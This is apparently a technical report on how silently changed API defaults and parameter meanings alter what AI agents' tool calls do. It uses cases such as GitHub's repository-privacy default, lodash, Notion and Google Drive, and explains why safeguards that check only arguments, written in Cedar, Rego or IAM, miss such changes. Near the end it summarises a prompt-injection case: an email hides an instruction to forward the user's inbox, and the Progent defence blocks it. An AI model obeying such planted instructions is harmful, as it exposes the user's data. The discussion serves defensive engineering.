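GitHub's change made it safer to omit the `private` argument on servers that have the new default, but it also gave people a reason to stop writing `private: true`. Under the old default, a careful team would have put that argument into its scripts and its instructions to agents. Once the tool description lists private as the default, the argument looks redundant, and a developer or coding agent tidying up the script may remove it. If the script later runs against a server still on release 1.3.0, it creates a public repository. Kim and Kang confirmed that a call with only a name creates a public repository on the old release and a private one on the new release, while an explicit `private: true` is safe on both.

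GitHub hosts one copy of the server, but customers who run GitHub Enterprise Server on their own machines can't use it with that product and have to install the local version. GitHub's sample configuration for the local version gives the package's name without a release number. Docker, which runs the package, normally reuses a copy it has already downloaded. Two colleagues with identical configuration files can therefore easily end up on different releases if one installed the server in May and the other in July.

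Users notice the opposite mistake quickly. Someone who wants a public repository and still relies on the old default gets a private one from release 1.4.0, and finds out as soon as an outsider can't open the link. But a repository accidentally made public under release 1.3.0 can go unnoticed for months, like the open Redis store.

Kubernetes callers could also have the opposite problem. An agent that expects a deletion to remove everything, but uses one of the older API versions, would leave the Pods running without a controller. The Pods would keep using paid computing capacity and might keep answering requests with data the operator believed was offline.

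## Parameters whose meaning changes while their name stays the same

Writing a value out usually protects a caller against a changed default, but not against a change in what the value means. If a call specifies every argument, the defaults *D* contribute nothing, and the formula from the first section shrinks to

E_v(a) = M_v(a)

so any change in the meaning *M* goes straight into the effect. The careful caller and the careless one both send the old value, and the service gives both of them the new reading.

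### An argument that no longer counts

The clearest library example is in lodash, a widely used collection of JavaScript helper functions. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases of lodash's `_.sample()`, which picks random elements from a list.

| Call | lodash 3.10.1 | lodash 4.17.21 |
|---|---|---|
| `_.sample(venues, 3)` | Three random venues, in an array | One random venue |
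| `_.sampleSize(venues, 3)` | Function doesn't exist | Three random venues, in an array |

The newer release of lodash ignores the argument 3 in the old call, which still runs because JavaScript doesn't check how many arguments a function receives. After the upgrade, a chat-bot plugin for polls about where to get coffee received a single object where it expected an array, stored an empty list of venues and failed six of its tests. The error messages pointed to the test file and didn't mention lodash.

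Unlike the plugin, a script that an agent wrote to pick three customers and email them an invitation may have no tests. After the same upgrade, the script could invite one customer or none.

Tools for agents can have the same problem that older Azure releases had with the network option. MCP's schemas use JSON Schema, which allows undeclared arguments unless the tool's author forbids them. If a new release drops an argument, a call that still includes it may pass validation while the tool ignores it.

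### Units and formats

Suppose a shop has a tool for issuing gift cards, and its `amount` argument is a whole number of cents. A new release starts reading the number as dollars. The agent sends the same call as before:

```json
{ "recipient": "dana@example.com", "amount": 5000 }
```

Dana gets a $50 gift card under the old release and a $5,000 one under the new release. The schema requires a whole number in both. The payment service would probably reject a refund larger than what the customer had spent, but a gift card has no earlier payment to check the amount against.

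This example is invented. tianpan.co's *Tool Behavior Drift*, a practitioner's blog post from May 2026, lists similar examples, including a pricing service that switches from decimals to whole cents and a calendar that starts moving 14:07 to 14:00 in one region. The post names no providers, so its examples illustrate what could happen but are weak evidence that it does.

The format of returned values matters too, because an agent often copies them into its next call. Chen and colleagues explain their repair method with a made-up function, `format_date`, that returns `2026-08-11` in one version and `11/08/2026` in the next. Both mean August 11, but if an agent passes the second to an American booking service, the service may well reserve a room for November 8. Google's ban on changing value formats covers even fields that only the service fills in, because customers parse these values or build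 database tables around them.

A returned list can also come to mean something narrower. X (formerly Twitter) returns a field called `participant_ids` with some direct-message events. According to X's Japanese changelog (*変更履歴*), since June 2025 the field has listed only the people who joined or left at that moment. An agent that still treats it as a list of everyone in the conversation could check it for outsiders before sending a confidential reply and miss any who had joined earlier.

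### An identifier that covers more objects

In September 2025, Notion, a service for shared notes and tables, changed what a database is. Each database used to hold one table but can now hold several, called data sources, each with its own columns. Notion's *FAQs* describe this as "rethinking what a 'database ID' in the API can do". Under API version 2025-09-03, released for the change, calls to the database addresses act on the database as a whole.

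Suppose a marketing team has a database called Campaigns, and an agent is cleaning up finished projects. It sends this to the database's address:

```json
{ "in_trash": true }
```

When Campaigns holds only one table, the call trashes that table. If a colleague has since added a second table for budgets, the same identifier covers both, so the call presumably trashes the budgets too. Notion's *Upgrade guide* describes a separate call that trashes a single data source by its own identifier.

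Notion prevented most of the silent failures here. Every request must name an API version, and requests under older versions keep working for databases with one data source. Once somebody adds a second data source, reading, writing or querying the database under an old version returns a validation error. The error lists the data sources' identifiers, so an agent that sees it can ask the user which table they meant. This protection ends when a team upgrades to the new version, because that version accepts the identifier with its wider meaning.

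Search is an exception. Under the older version, a database with two data sources disappears from an existing connection's search results. An agent that searches for the Campaigns database before creating it would conclude that it doesn't exist and might create a duplicate.

Access can grow in the same way. Notion sets permissions for the whole database, so every person and bot with access to Campaigns can also reach the new budget table, including an agent whose operator approved access when the database had only one table.

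### The same request, processed differently

Google Drive once allowed a file to be in several folders at once. In March 2020, Google announced that this would end on September 30, after which every item would have exactly one location. *Simplifying Google Drive's folder structure and sharing models* (Pirila, 2020) lists the effects on existing API calls, the most serious of which concerns a file's owner. For example, a program acting for the owner of a budget spreadsheet in the folder Finance might add the spreadsheet to the folder Board.

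| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Where the spreadsheet is | Finance and Board | Board only |
| People with access through Finance | Keep it | Lose it |
| People with access given directly on the file | Keep it | Keep it |

The call used to add the file to another folder, but now it moves the file there. The owner's program can move the file even out of folders the owner can't access. Other users can't add a second folder at all, so only the owner's program can accidentally cut off a whole department's access to the file this way.

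The effect of removing a file from its last folder also changed. The file used to end up in no folder, but now it goes to the owner's My Drive, the top level of their personal storage.

The change applied to both versions 2 and 3 of the Drive API, so staying on the older version offered no protection. Google gave six months' notice and provided a parameter, `enforceSingleParent`, that let developers test the new behaviour before Google enforced it for everyone.

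In May 2026, X moved its search to a new index, and the same keyword queries stopped returning retweets. The endpoints that count matching posts moved to the new index too, so their totals presumably fell. An agent that uses these endpoints to track complaints about a product might report that customers are complaining less. X's Filtered Stream, which delivers matching posts as they appear, didn't change, so an agent that uses both search and the stream for the same keyword now gets retweets only from the stream.

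### Null and absent

JSON, the text format of most API calls, allows a caller to leave a field out or to include it with the value `null`. Some services treat these as the same thing and others don't. Notion's guide has an example of editing a table's columns that includes this:

```json
{ "properties": { "In stock": null } }
```

The `null` removes the "In stock" column. Leaving "In stock" out of the call would have left the column alone. Notion's examples use `null` this way both before and after the 2025 change, so nobody's call changed its effect. But a provider that used to ignore nulls could adopt the same rule later. For a tool that updates customer records, the result would look like this:

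| Arguments | If `null` means "not given" | If `null` means "clear this" |
|---|---|---|
| `{"id": 71, "name": "Dana Ruiz"}` | Phone number stays | Phone number stays |
| `{"id": 71, "name": "Dana Ruiz", "phone": null}` | Phone number stays | Service erases the phone number |

This change is riskier for an agent instructed to fill in every field, because it may write `null` for anything the user didn't mention, and those calls start deleting data. An agent that omits the fields it doesn't need is safe from this particular change but more exposed to a changed default.

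### A call that costs more

X also shows how a call can keep its visible result and change its price. When X piloted pay-per-use pricing in October 2025, creating any content cost $0.01. Since April 20, 2026, creating a post has cost $0.015, or $0.20 if the post contains a web address. Consider this call:

```json
{ "text": "Our winter opening hours: example.com/hours" }
```

The post that appears on X is the same at either price. An agent that publishes fifty such posts a day would spend $15 in thirty days at the pilot rate and $300 at the new rate. The announcement in X's changelog is dated April 16, four days before the new prices applied.

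The price of a request depends partly on facts that aren't in its arguments. A "summoned" reply, where the author of the original post mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts, still costs $0.01. Reading a user's own list of followers costs $0.001 per follower if that user also owns the app that sends the request. The standard rate on X's price list is $0.010, so the same request can cost ten times as much through an app that someone else owns, as it would with many hosted agents.

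It's debatable whether a call's price is part of its meaning, but when an agent spends its operator's money, the charge is one of the call's effects. A person who approved fifty posts a day at one cent each might not have approved them at twenty cents each. However, a developer who only cares whether the post appears would say the call hasn't changed, and Google's compatibility rules don't mention prices.

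X lets customers set a spending limit for each billing cycle and blocks further requests once they reach it. This limits the cost of a price rise regardless of the arguments in a request, but it also blocks cheap calls, including those that delete a mistaken post. The optional automatic top-up instead adds credit, which allows more spending. X limits top-ups to one every five minutes, so a $25 top-up, X's example amount, could still repeat twelve times in an hour.

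### Handlers that change behind an identical description

In most of these cases, the provider published something a diligent operator could have read. Kim and Kang found two MCP servers where a call's effect changed between releases while the tool's description stayed the same.

DBHub is an MCP server that lets agents run commands on a database. Its read-only mode is supposed to let an agent look things up without changing anything. Kim and Kang sent the same call to two releases in that mode. Release 0.22.2 altered the database, and release 0.22.6 refused the call with the error `READONLY_VIOLATION`, in five runs out of five. DBHub's code classifies each command as reading or writing, and the older classifier let this command through.

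The other case is Reference Git, an MCP server for the version-control program Git. In all three runs, release 2025.11.25 created a file when given a particular argument, while release 2025.12.18 rejected the same argument.

Kim and Kang checked a wider set of releases and found the unsafe behaviour in four releases of each server.

The model could not have detected the change by rereading the tool description, nor could the operator by comparing the descriptions of two releases. The DBHub case seems more worrying because people relax other controls when a tool is read-only. An operator might reasonably let an agent run any command in that mode without review. On 0.22.2, the safety of that decision depended on a flawed classifier, and the flaw was not visible in the tool's arguments or description.

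### When a bug fix changes the meaning

DBHub's newer release is plainly better, and few people would want a rule forbidding it, but the fix also changed what a valid call does. A nightly maintenance job that sent such a command through the read-only connection would have worked before the update and failed after it.

Google's AIP-180 forbids changes to visible behaviour that are likely to break "reasonable user code", even if the provider never documented or supported that behaviour. Google admits that applying the rule takes judgment, and that a broad enough reading would prevent all changes, which it doesn't intend.

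The DBHub fix probably passes this test, because code that writes through a read-only connection isn't very reasonable. X's search change is harder to judge, because it can correct one reasonable query and break another. Without retweets, a researcher who wants to know how many people wrote something themselves gets cleaner results, but a press office that measures how far a story has spread loses most of what it was measuring.

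lodash removed the count in a new major release, which may break old uses. Google's Drive change had no such cover. It altered calls in two existing API versions, in a way that could take access away from people, and seems hard to reconcile with the present text of AIP-180.

Once a Google Drive file can have only one folder, no call can put it in two. A provider in this position can either reject the old request or do the nearest thing to it. Notion rejects an old call when a database identifier has become ambiguous. Google rejected some of the Drive calls and turned calls from a file's owner into moves. Rejection looks like the better choice when the nearest thing has side effects that the caller didn't ask for, even though it breaks more programs on the day of the change.

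The word "reasonable" in Google's rule is harder to apply to agents, because the rule assumes that callers learned the API from roughly the same documentation. A model may write a call from the tool description it has just read, or from old code in its training data. If it learned `_.sample(list, 3)` from programs written for lodash 3, it may write the same call for lodash 4, where it will run but return one element instead of three. A provider can therefore keep all its compatibility promises without protecting a caller that learned the old meaning.

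## How common these changes are and how many are noticed

No published study seems to have measured how often a changed default alters what an AI agent does. The nearest evidence comes from software libraries, because researchers can download old and new releases and compare them. In one large study of libraries, changes to defaults and options made up about four in ten of the behavioural breaking changes examined. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 cover web APIs and MCP servers, but most use data in which a changed default wouldn't show up.

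### Documented breaking changes in JavaScript packages

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem*, studied npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. They randomly sampled 381 projects from 35,786 with more than 50 GitHub stars and found 5,242 commits (recorded changes to the code) that the developers had described as breaking. They removed commits that didn't touch the working code, had very long messages or declared several breaking changes at once, which left 2,724. The developers had also explained their reasons for 1,519 of these, and Kong and colleagues sorted those reasons by type.

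Behavioural changes made up 1,034 of the 1,519 (68%). Most of the rest removed, renamed or moved something, or changed a function's arguments, which usually makes an old call fail. Kong and colleagues describe four main types of behavioural change, covering 555 commits.

| What changed | Commits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How the code processes an option | 231 | The package installer pnpm stopped accepting `--store-path` as another name for `--store` |
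| What happens when a value isn't provided | 203 | npm's command-line tool began using a print depth of 0 when the user gave none |
| What a function returns | 79 | The database library Mongoose began returning a plain array instead of its own kind |
| How the code handles errors | 42 | The web framework Angular began treating status codes outside 200–299 as errors |

Changes to what happens when a value isn't provided make up 37% of the 555 commits in the four types, and about 20% of all 1,034 behavioural changes. The 20% figure is safer to quote, but it could be an underestimate if some of the other 479 changes also involved defaults.

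These are counts of documented changes, so they don't give the chance that a particular update changes a default. The 381 projects had just over a million commits in total, so few commits contain a documented change of default. However, Kong and colleagues discarded more than 3,700 of the commits marked as breaking before sorting any, and they didn't collect changes that developers never marked as breaking.

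### What tests catch

Kong and colleagues also checked how many of the 2,724 documented changes the projects' own regression tests would catch. Regression tests check that things that used to work still do. For each commit, the researchers ran the existing tests on the old code and then on the new code. A change counted as caught if the tests passed on the old code and failed on the new. The tests caught 2,206 of the changes (81%) and missed 518 (19%).

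Some of the missed changes matter only in unusual conditions. octokit/rest.js, a library for GitHub's API, dropped an option for following redirects. This makes a difference only when a server returns a redirect, and no test covered that case. The messaging library socket.io removed the `Socket#binary` method, and its tests still passed. Several months later, a developer asked what to use instead.

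The 19% covers every type of breaking change, including removals and renamings, which make a test fail at once if it uses the old name. The share for behavioural changes alone is probably higher. The tests also came from the maintainers of these popular projects, and developers who only use a library are unlikely to test it as thoroughly. In everyday work, a maintainer who changes a default will often update the tests in the same commit, so the project's tests pass and give its users no warning.

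Kong and colleagues then sampled 16,371 commits, whether or not anyone had marked them as breaking, and found 173 that made existing tests fail. Developers had documented 165 of these, or 95.4%. That rate covers only changes that the tests caught. If no test covers a default and its developer doesn't think of the change as breaking, the change is counted neither as a test failure nor as a documented breaking change. Gaps in tests and gaps in documentation probably overlap a good deal, since people tend to write both tests and warnings about the behaviour they have in mind.

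### Changed defaults in scikit-learn, NumPy and pandas

Montandon, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 data science libraries*, counted changed defaults separately from other changes and found 93 in three Python libraries: scikit-learn for machine learning, NumPy for numerical work and pandas for tables of data. They then studied the potential impact on more than 500,000 clients, or programs that use these libraries. The changes affect 35% of scikit-learn's clients but only 0.13% of NumPy's.

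Scikit-learn changed far more defaults, but this explains only part of the difference. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, reports 77 changed defaults in scikit-learn, 11 in pandas and 5 in NumPy. Scikit-learn therefore changed about 15 times as many defaults as NumPy, while its 35% is about 270 times NumPy's 0.13%.

A rough calculation separates the number of changes from their reach. Suppose that each change in a library reaches the same share *p* of its clients, independently of the others. The share of clients that at least one of *n* changes reaches is then

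1 − (1 − p)^n

If the changes within each library were independent and affected equal shares of clients, each share (*p*) would be about 0.56% for scikit-learn, which had 77 changes and a total of 35%, and about 0.026% for NumPy, which had five changes and a total of 0.13%. An average scikit-learn change would then affect roughly twenty times as large a share of clients as an average NumPy change. The changes aren't actually equal or independent, and one change to a very popular function could account for much of the 35%.

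The difference probably comes from how people use the two libraries. Scikit-learn models have many technical settings, and users often leave most of them at their defaults. For example, `SVC()` creates a classifier without specifying any settings. A typical NumPy call mainly needs the numbers to work on, and its optional arguments serve less common needs, so changing a default there may affect very few programs.

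In release 0.22, scikit-learn changed the default of `SVC`'s `gamma` argument from `auto` to `scale`. In an example that Chen and colleagues reproduce in their review, this raised the accuracy of an unchanged program from 0.05 to 0.82, and the program raised no error. Most users would welcome that, although someone comparing this month's results with last month's could draw a badly wrong conclusion. The 35% counted as affected therefore includes programs that a change improved, and probably some in which it made no practical difference. It measures exposure, as would a count of the agents that omitted `private` when GitHub changed its default.

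### Why silent changes are the hardest to diagnose

The 2026 review covers JavaScript, Java, Python, web APIs and Linux distributions. Of its 21 studies on kinds of breaking change, 18 examine changes in form, such as a removed function, and nine examine changes in behaviour. Yet most breaking changes in npm were behavioural. Chen and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the difficulty of measuring changes in behaviour. A program can list removed functions by comparing two versions of the code, but finding a change in behaviour requires a test or someone reading the code.

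Developers also find silent changes hard to diagnose. If an update removes a function, a Java compiler identifies the line that used it. If an update makes the program crash, the crash at least produces an error, though not always a helpful one. The review cites a Java study in which nearly half of one group of errors had no meaningful message, and almost all of them surfaced far from the call that led to them. A changed default may produce no error at all, so somebody has to notice that the result is wrong, suspect the library instead of their own code or data, and then work out which release changed the default. When an agent emails the wrong guests, people will probably blame the model first.

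Changes that are hard to test for also seem to cause a disproportionate share of bugs. In another Java study in the review, 105 of 296 behavioural changes (36%) needed more than a simple check to detect, but they caused 60 of the 112 real bugs (54%) that the researchers traced to behavioural changes.

Counting complaints and repairs won't show how many people were affected either. The review cites research on Pharo, a small programming language, in which API changes potentially affected 61% of client programs but only 5% were changed in response. Chen and colleagues explain that most clients don't use the changed part or don't upgrade. That makes sense for a removed function, but when a default changes, the developers of some unchanged clients may not have noticed.

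### Measurements of web APIs

The largest count of changes to web APIs in the review covers 3,075 APIs. In 1,211 of them, or 39%, the provider had removed an address without first marking it as deprecated. The most frequent change, to the type of a value in a response, occurred 23,048 times across 714 APIs. The review reports no figure from this count for changed defaults.

Such a figure should be possible to get. Many providers describe their API in an OpenAPI file, a standard format that lists the calls and their arguments and can give a default for each argument. Comparing old versions of the file would show when a declared default changed. *EVOSCAT* (2025), which presents a tool for visualising how software changes, uses a dataset of the histories of these files from public GitHub repositories. For each commit, the dataset records the size of the API and how many of its addresses a security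 mechanism covers, among other measures. The paper doesn't mention a count of defaults. Even a full count would miss any default that the provider applies but doesn't put in the file.

### Measurements of MCP servers

Two studies follow the public registry of MCP servers, which stores a short entry for each server. *Same Name, Different Server* compared the entries of 8,900 servers with more than one version. Between versions, 51.1% changed their description, packages or network addresses, and 40.6% did so "silently", keeping the same identifiers while the text or destination changed. The 40.6% includes every server that reworded its description, which 36.4% did. The 4.2% that moved an address to a different host seem more important for an agent, because a different machine may then be answering its calls.

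Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked the same registry for 89 days and got much lower figures. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way, and 3.3% had a changed description. The 51.1% figure is higher partly because it leaves out servers with only one version. Of all 21,643 servers in the registry, 21% changed over about eleven months. Bharti also found that the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes, so how often an operator encounters changes will depend heavily on which servers its agents use.

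Neither study could have recorded a changed default. Bharti tracked descriptions of at most 100 characters, each covering a whole server, and the registry doesn't include the tools' arguments.

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the tools in 9,273 versions of 515 servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Liu and colleagues sort the changes into 18 patterns. Adding an optional parameter is among the six most common, but there is no pattern for a changed default.

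They also tested how well agents cope with changed tools, using servers that a language model had altered in realistic ways. Task completion scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These agents could read the new tool descriptions, so at least some models struggled even when the changes were visible to them. Newer models may do better.

Of the MCP studies, only the one by Ameur and colleagues counts changed defaults separately. They compared successive releases of 39 servers, 604 releases in all, and found 1,197 cases in which a tool's schema changed. Every old call stayed valid in 580 of these cases. Among those 580, at least 167 tools gained a new field and only one changed a default.

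New optional fields may well be more common than changed defaults, but this comparison exaggerates the gap because it covers only defaults declared in a schema. For example, the Azure server's new network option would have counted as a new field at most. In another 807 cases, only a tool's title or description changed, and some of those edits could have altered a default stated in the text. Kim and Kang also found that some tools' effects changed while their descriptions stayed identical, which comparing schemas cannot detect.

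The sample is also limited to official reference servers and 15 of the most downloaded third-party packages, all of which run on the user's own machine. It includes no hosted servers, such as Google's calendar server, where a default can change without a release that anyone could download and compare.

### The 107 real changes in DriftBench

Agents also work from skills, which are written procedures for jobs such as deploying a website. A skill goes out of date when the packages, addresses or settings it mentions change. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces DriftBench, a benchmark that tests whether software can spot outdated skills. DriftBench includes 107 real changes from sources such as the package registries npm and PyPI, matched to 22 skills.

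DriftBench has eight types of change, five of which occur among the 107 changes. New defaults have no type of their own, though they could fall under "configuration change". Fan and colleagues collected the 107 changes from registries and changelogs to serve as test cases, so the set can't be used to estimate how often such changes happen.

The SkillGuard detector compares the values a skill relies on with the old values in a list of known changes. With the best model tested, it found 76% of the outdated items and raised no false alarms. Changed defaults are probably among the hardest cases for this method, because a skill that leaves out an argument usually doesn't mention its value either, which gives the detector little to match.

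### Applying library figures to live services

Library users can put off an upgrade, and many do. One study in the 2026 review found that client projects ignored 69% of new releases. The delay gives other people time to find and report problems.

Web services often don't allow that delay. In *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023), all 17 participants said they raise an API's version number for a breaking change but put other changes straight into the current version. A new default that a provider wrongly treats as harmless could therefore affect more callers, and sooner, in a web service than in a library, but the provider can also reverse it for everyone at once.

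These studies count commits, exposed programs, altered schemas or failed tasks. None measures harm from an agent's call, such as repositories made public by mistake or customers charged the wrong amount. One changed default on a widely used server could cause more harm than all 203 changes in the npm study.

Providers are in the best position to measure this because they can see how many calls omit an argument before and after they change its default. But they may not have kept the records they need. For example, GitHub's MCP server used to turn an omitted `private` into an explicit `false`, so unless GitHub kept the original calls, it can't tell how many of the resulting repositories callers had asked to make public.

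## Why safeguards that read only the arguments miss the change

Operators can put their own safeguards in front of an agent's tools to help keep its calls harmless, and test them before the agent starts work. Many of these safeguards check only the tool's name and the arguments sent, which stay the same when a provider changes a default.

A function *g* can stand for such a safeguard. It takes the arguments sent, *a* (counting the tool's name as one of them), and returns "allow" or "block". To test it, a team sends a set of calls *T* through the safeguard to version *v* of a service and checks what the allowed calls do. If none of them does any harm, the test has established this:

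for every *a* in *T*, if g(a) = allow, then E_v(a) is harmless

E_v(a) is the effect of the call under version *v*, as in the first section. When the service moves to version *w*, g(a) can't change because the arguments haven't changed. But the effect becomes E_w(a), which the team never tested, so the team can no longer use the result to judge whether the allowed calls are harmless.

Suppose a call is harmless under *v* and harmful under *w*. A safeguard that depends only on *a* must give the same answer in both cases. If it allows the call, it allows harm after the change, and if it blocks the call, it blocks a harmless action before the change. The team can choose which mistake it prefers, but no rule about the arguments, however sophisticated, avoids both.

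### One create_event call under four rules

Take an invented calendar tool, `create_event`, with an optional argument `notify` that determines whether guests get an email. Its default is `false`. An agent working for a personnel manager pencils in a sensitive meeting:

```json
{
  "title": "Leeds office: closure options",
  "start": "2027-01-14T15:00:00",
  "guests": ["dana@example.com", "sam@example.com"]
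}
```

Dana and Sam work in Leeds and haven't heard about the closure. The manager wants them on the guest list now but plans to tell them in person first. Under the old default, the call puts the event on the manager's calendar without emailing them. After the provider changes the default to `true`, the same call emails both of them the event's title.

Here are four rules the company might have put in front of the tool, with the decision each one gives for this call.

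| Rule | Decision before and after | Result under the old default | Result under the new default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if `notify` is true | Allow | No emails | Dana and Sam get emails |
| Allow only if `notify` is false | Block | A harmless call fails | No emails |
| Allow `create_event` by name | Allow | No emails | Dana and Sam get emails |
| Require `notify` to be present | Block | A harmless call fails | No emails |

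A natural safeguard against unwanted emails is the rule "block if `notify` is true". In tests before the change, it stops every call that would send emails and allows the rest. After the default changes to true, the rule still blocks calls that include `notify: true`, but it allows calls that omit the argument, which now send the same emails.

The rule "Allow only if `notify` is false" blocks a call that omits `notify` only because it doesn't treat a missing value as false. An author who knew the old default might make the rule treat it as false, to avoid refusing calls needlessly. The safeguard would then contain its own copy of the old default, and would allow the call until someone updated that copy.

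Rules that demand explicit values are a useful remedy for changed defaults because they make the agent choose a value. But a rule that only requires `notify` to be present accepts either value. If the agent sends the call again with `notify: true`, the rule allows it and the emails go out, whatever the default is.

The other two kinds of change get past more of these rules. If the provider had just introduced `notify`, with `true` as its default, the company could not yet have written any of the three rules that mention it. If the provider changed what `false` means, so that guests got no email but still got a phone alert, a call with an explicit `notify: false` would pass all four rules.

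### How policy languages treat a missing value

The table is based on an ordinary person's reading of each rule. But companies write their rules in policy languages, which differ in how they handle missing values, so two rules that sound the same in English can produce opposite results for the draft event.

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS in which each policy either permits or forbids something. A request goes through if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. If a policy reads a missing attribute, an error occurs and Cedar ignores the whole policy. Ignoring a policy that permits is safe, because a request fails unless some policy permits it. But a policy that forbids "might unexpectedly fail to block access", according to Cedar's documentation.

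One Cloud Please, a personal blog, describes a Cedar policy that forbids connections to an administrators' endpoint unless `viaAdminNetwork` is true. The author expected the system that supplies this value to send `false` when a connection comes from another network, but it leaves the value out. Cedar therefore skips the prohibition, a general policy permits the connection, and the only trace is an error in the diagnostic output.

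The same thing would happen to a policy that forbids `create_event` unless `context.input.notify == false`. The draft event would go through because the policy never takes effect.

Cedar offers a `has` operator for this problem, and an optional validator that flags any policy that reads an optional attribute without first checking that it exists. An author who gets that warning can fix it in two ways:

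```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"create_event", resource)
when { context.input has notify && context.input.notify == true };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"create_event", resource)
unless { context.input has notify && context.input.notify == false };
```

Neither policy produces an error any more. The `when` version still allows the draft event, because a missing `notify` isn't true, while the `unless` version blocks it. Both pass validation, so acting on the warning removes the error but doesn't settle how to treat a missing value.

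Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose program for evaluating rules. An expression that refers to a missing value is "undefined" in Rego, and Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* notes that this includes comparisons with `!=`. A rule that allows the call if `input.notify != true` therefore doesn't allow the draft event. But the keyword `not` succeeds when the expression after it is undefined, so a rule that allows the call if `not input.notify` does allow the draft event, even though most people would translate both rules as "allow unless notify is true".

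Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* includes a rule of the second type, which allows a request if `not input.user.external`. It admits any user whose record lacks the `external` field. The same examples use `not` to reject a request that has no email address. That pattern works poorly for a true-or-false argument, because a rule that rejected requests on `not input.notify` would also reject those from agents that had carefully set `notify` to false. Open Policy Agent also recommends starting with `default allow := false`, which turns an undefined result into a refusal. This helps when the `!=` rule is undefined, but not with the `not` rule, which comes out true.

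AWS has an older language, IAM (Identity and Access Management), for controlling access to its own services. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, an ordinary condition is false when its key is missing, but a negated one, such as `StringNotLike`, is true. If `notify` were a key in IAM, a statement allowing the call when `notify` is "not equal to true" would allow the draft event, while the equivalent comparison in Rego would not.

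IAM policy authors can also add `IfExists` to a condition, which makes it true when the key is missing. AWS shows why this is useful with a policy meant to let people start only certain types of virtual machine. Starting one also involves other resources, such as disk images and security groups, which have no machine type. The plain condition fails on those, so nobody can start any machine until the author adds `IfExists`. An author who has learned this may well use `IfExists` out of habit for an optional argument, and the condition will then pass when the argument is omitted.

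Many safeguards also check calls against the tool's own schema. MCP schemas use JSON Schema, which has a `default` keyword, but JSON Schema's *Annotations* explains that validation never uses the keyword's value to fill in what is missing. The default doesn't even have to be valid under the schema that declares it. A company could use a schema that accepts only `false` for `notify` but declares `true` as the default, and the draft event would still pass.

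The next table combines these, assuming that each Cedar policy that forbids is paired with another that permits the tool by name, and that the Rego policies deny by default. The IAM rows are written as if `notify` were a condition key.

| Language | Rule | When `notify` is missing | Draft event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Forbid when `notify == true` | Error, policy ignored | Goes through |
| Cedar | Forbid unless `notify == false` | Error, policy ignored | Goes through |
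| Cedar | Permit when `notify == false` | Error, policy ignored | Blocked |
| Cedar | Forbid unless `has notify` and `notify == false` | Policy applies | Blocked |
| Rego | Allow if `input.notify != true` | Undefined | Blocked |
| Rego | Allow if `not input.notify` | True | Goes through |
| IAM | Allow with `Bool`, "false" | No match | Blocked |
| IAM | Allow with `BoolIfExists`, "false" | Match | Goes through |
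| IAM | Allow with `StringNotEquals`, "true" | Match | Goes through |
| JSON Schema | `notify` must be `false`, but is optional | Nothing to check | Goes through |

Every result in the last column is the same whether the tool's default is `false` or `true`. Some of these rules are safe after the change, but only because they already refused the call when it was harmless. A company annoyed by those refusals would probably have loosened the rule before the default changed.

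### Products that match tool names and arguments

Companies can now buy this kind of safeguard for agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (March 2026) announced one for AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. AgentCore's gateway sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against the customer's policies before passing it on.

AWS's *Policy Overview* gives the example of an agent that asks a refund tool to refund order 12345, with `amount` set to 450. The gateway takes the user's identity from a login token and the action from the tool's name, and it copies the two arguments into a field called `context.input`. A policy permits refunds when `context.input.amount < 500`, so the call goes through. For the draft event, `context.input` would hold a title, a start time and two guests. It would have no `notify`, whether or not the service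 was about to notify the guests.

The policies must fit a schema that AgentCore generates from the tool descriptions. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, AgentCore converts each argument's type to a Cedar type, so a boolean becomes `Bool` and an integer becomes `Long`. AWS doesn't mention converting defaults. A changed default may therefore leave the schema unchanged, with nothing to prompt anyone to review the policies.

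The refund rule also misses a change of units like the one in the gift card example, because 450 is less than 500 whether the tool reads it as cents or dollars.

The AWS security blog post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* presents consistency as one of the product's main strengths. Cedar policies "always produce the same authorization decision for identical requests", regardless of the state of the system. This helps when an attacker has tricked the model, because the attacker can't get an exception to a fixed rule. But an identical request also gets the same decision after the service changes.

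AWS also offers mathematical analysis of the policies themselves. The analysis can find a policy that can never permit anything, or show that an edit made a set of policies more permissive. In AWS's example, a small change to a discount rule allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rule would have stopped. If a team ran the same comparison on its calendar policies before and after the default changed, the result would be "equivalent", because nobody had edited the policies and the analysis doesn't cover what the permitted calls do.

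AgentCore policies can now consider more than the current call. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* describes conditions based on the time of day, scores from content filters, and earlier events in the session. One AWS sample permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent has looked up in the past hour, and it gets the account number from the earlier response. A company could perhaps use this feature to permit `push_files` on GitHub only after a response showed that the repository was private. The feature wouldn't help with the draft event, because Dana and Sam receive their emails before there is any response to read.

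*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar safeguard, which allows a call only if it matches a rule about the tool's name and arguments. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list that arrived by email. A language model writes an initial set of rules from the user's request and updates them as the agent learns more. Once the agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, the model narrows the rule for Slack messages to `to=alice` with any text. When another email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, Progent blocks that call because no rule allows it.

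Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for such attacks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another set, ASB. These results are impressive, and changed defaults don't undermine them, because the tests measure attacks that involve calls the user's task doesn't need, whereas a changed default alters a call the task requires.

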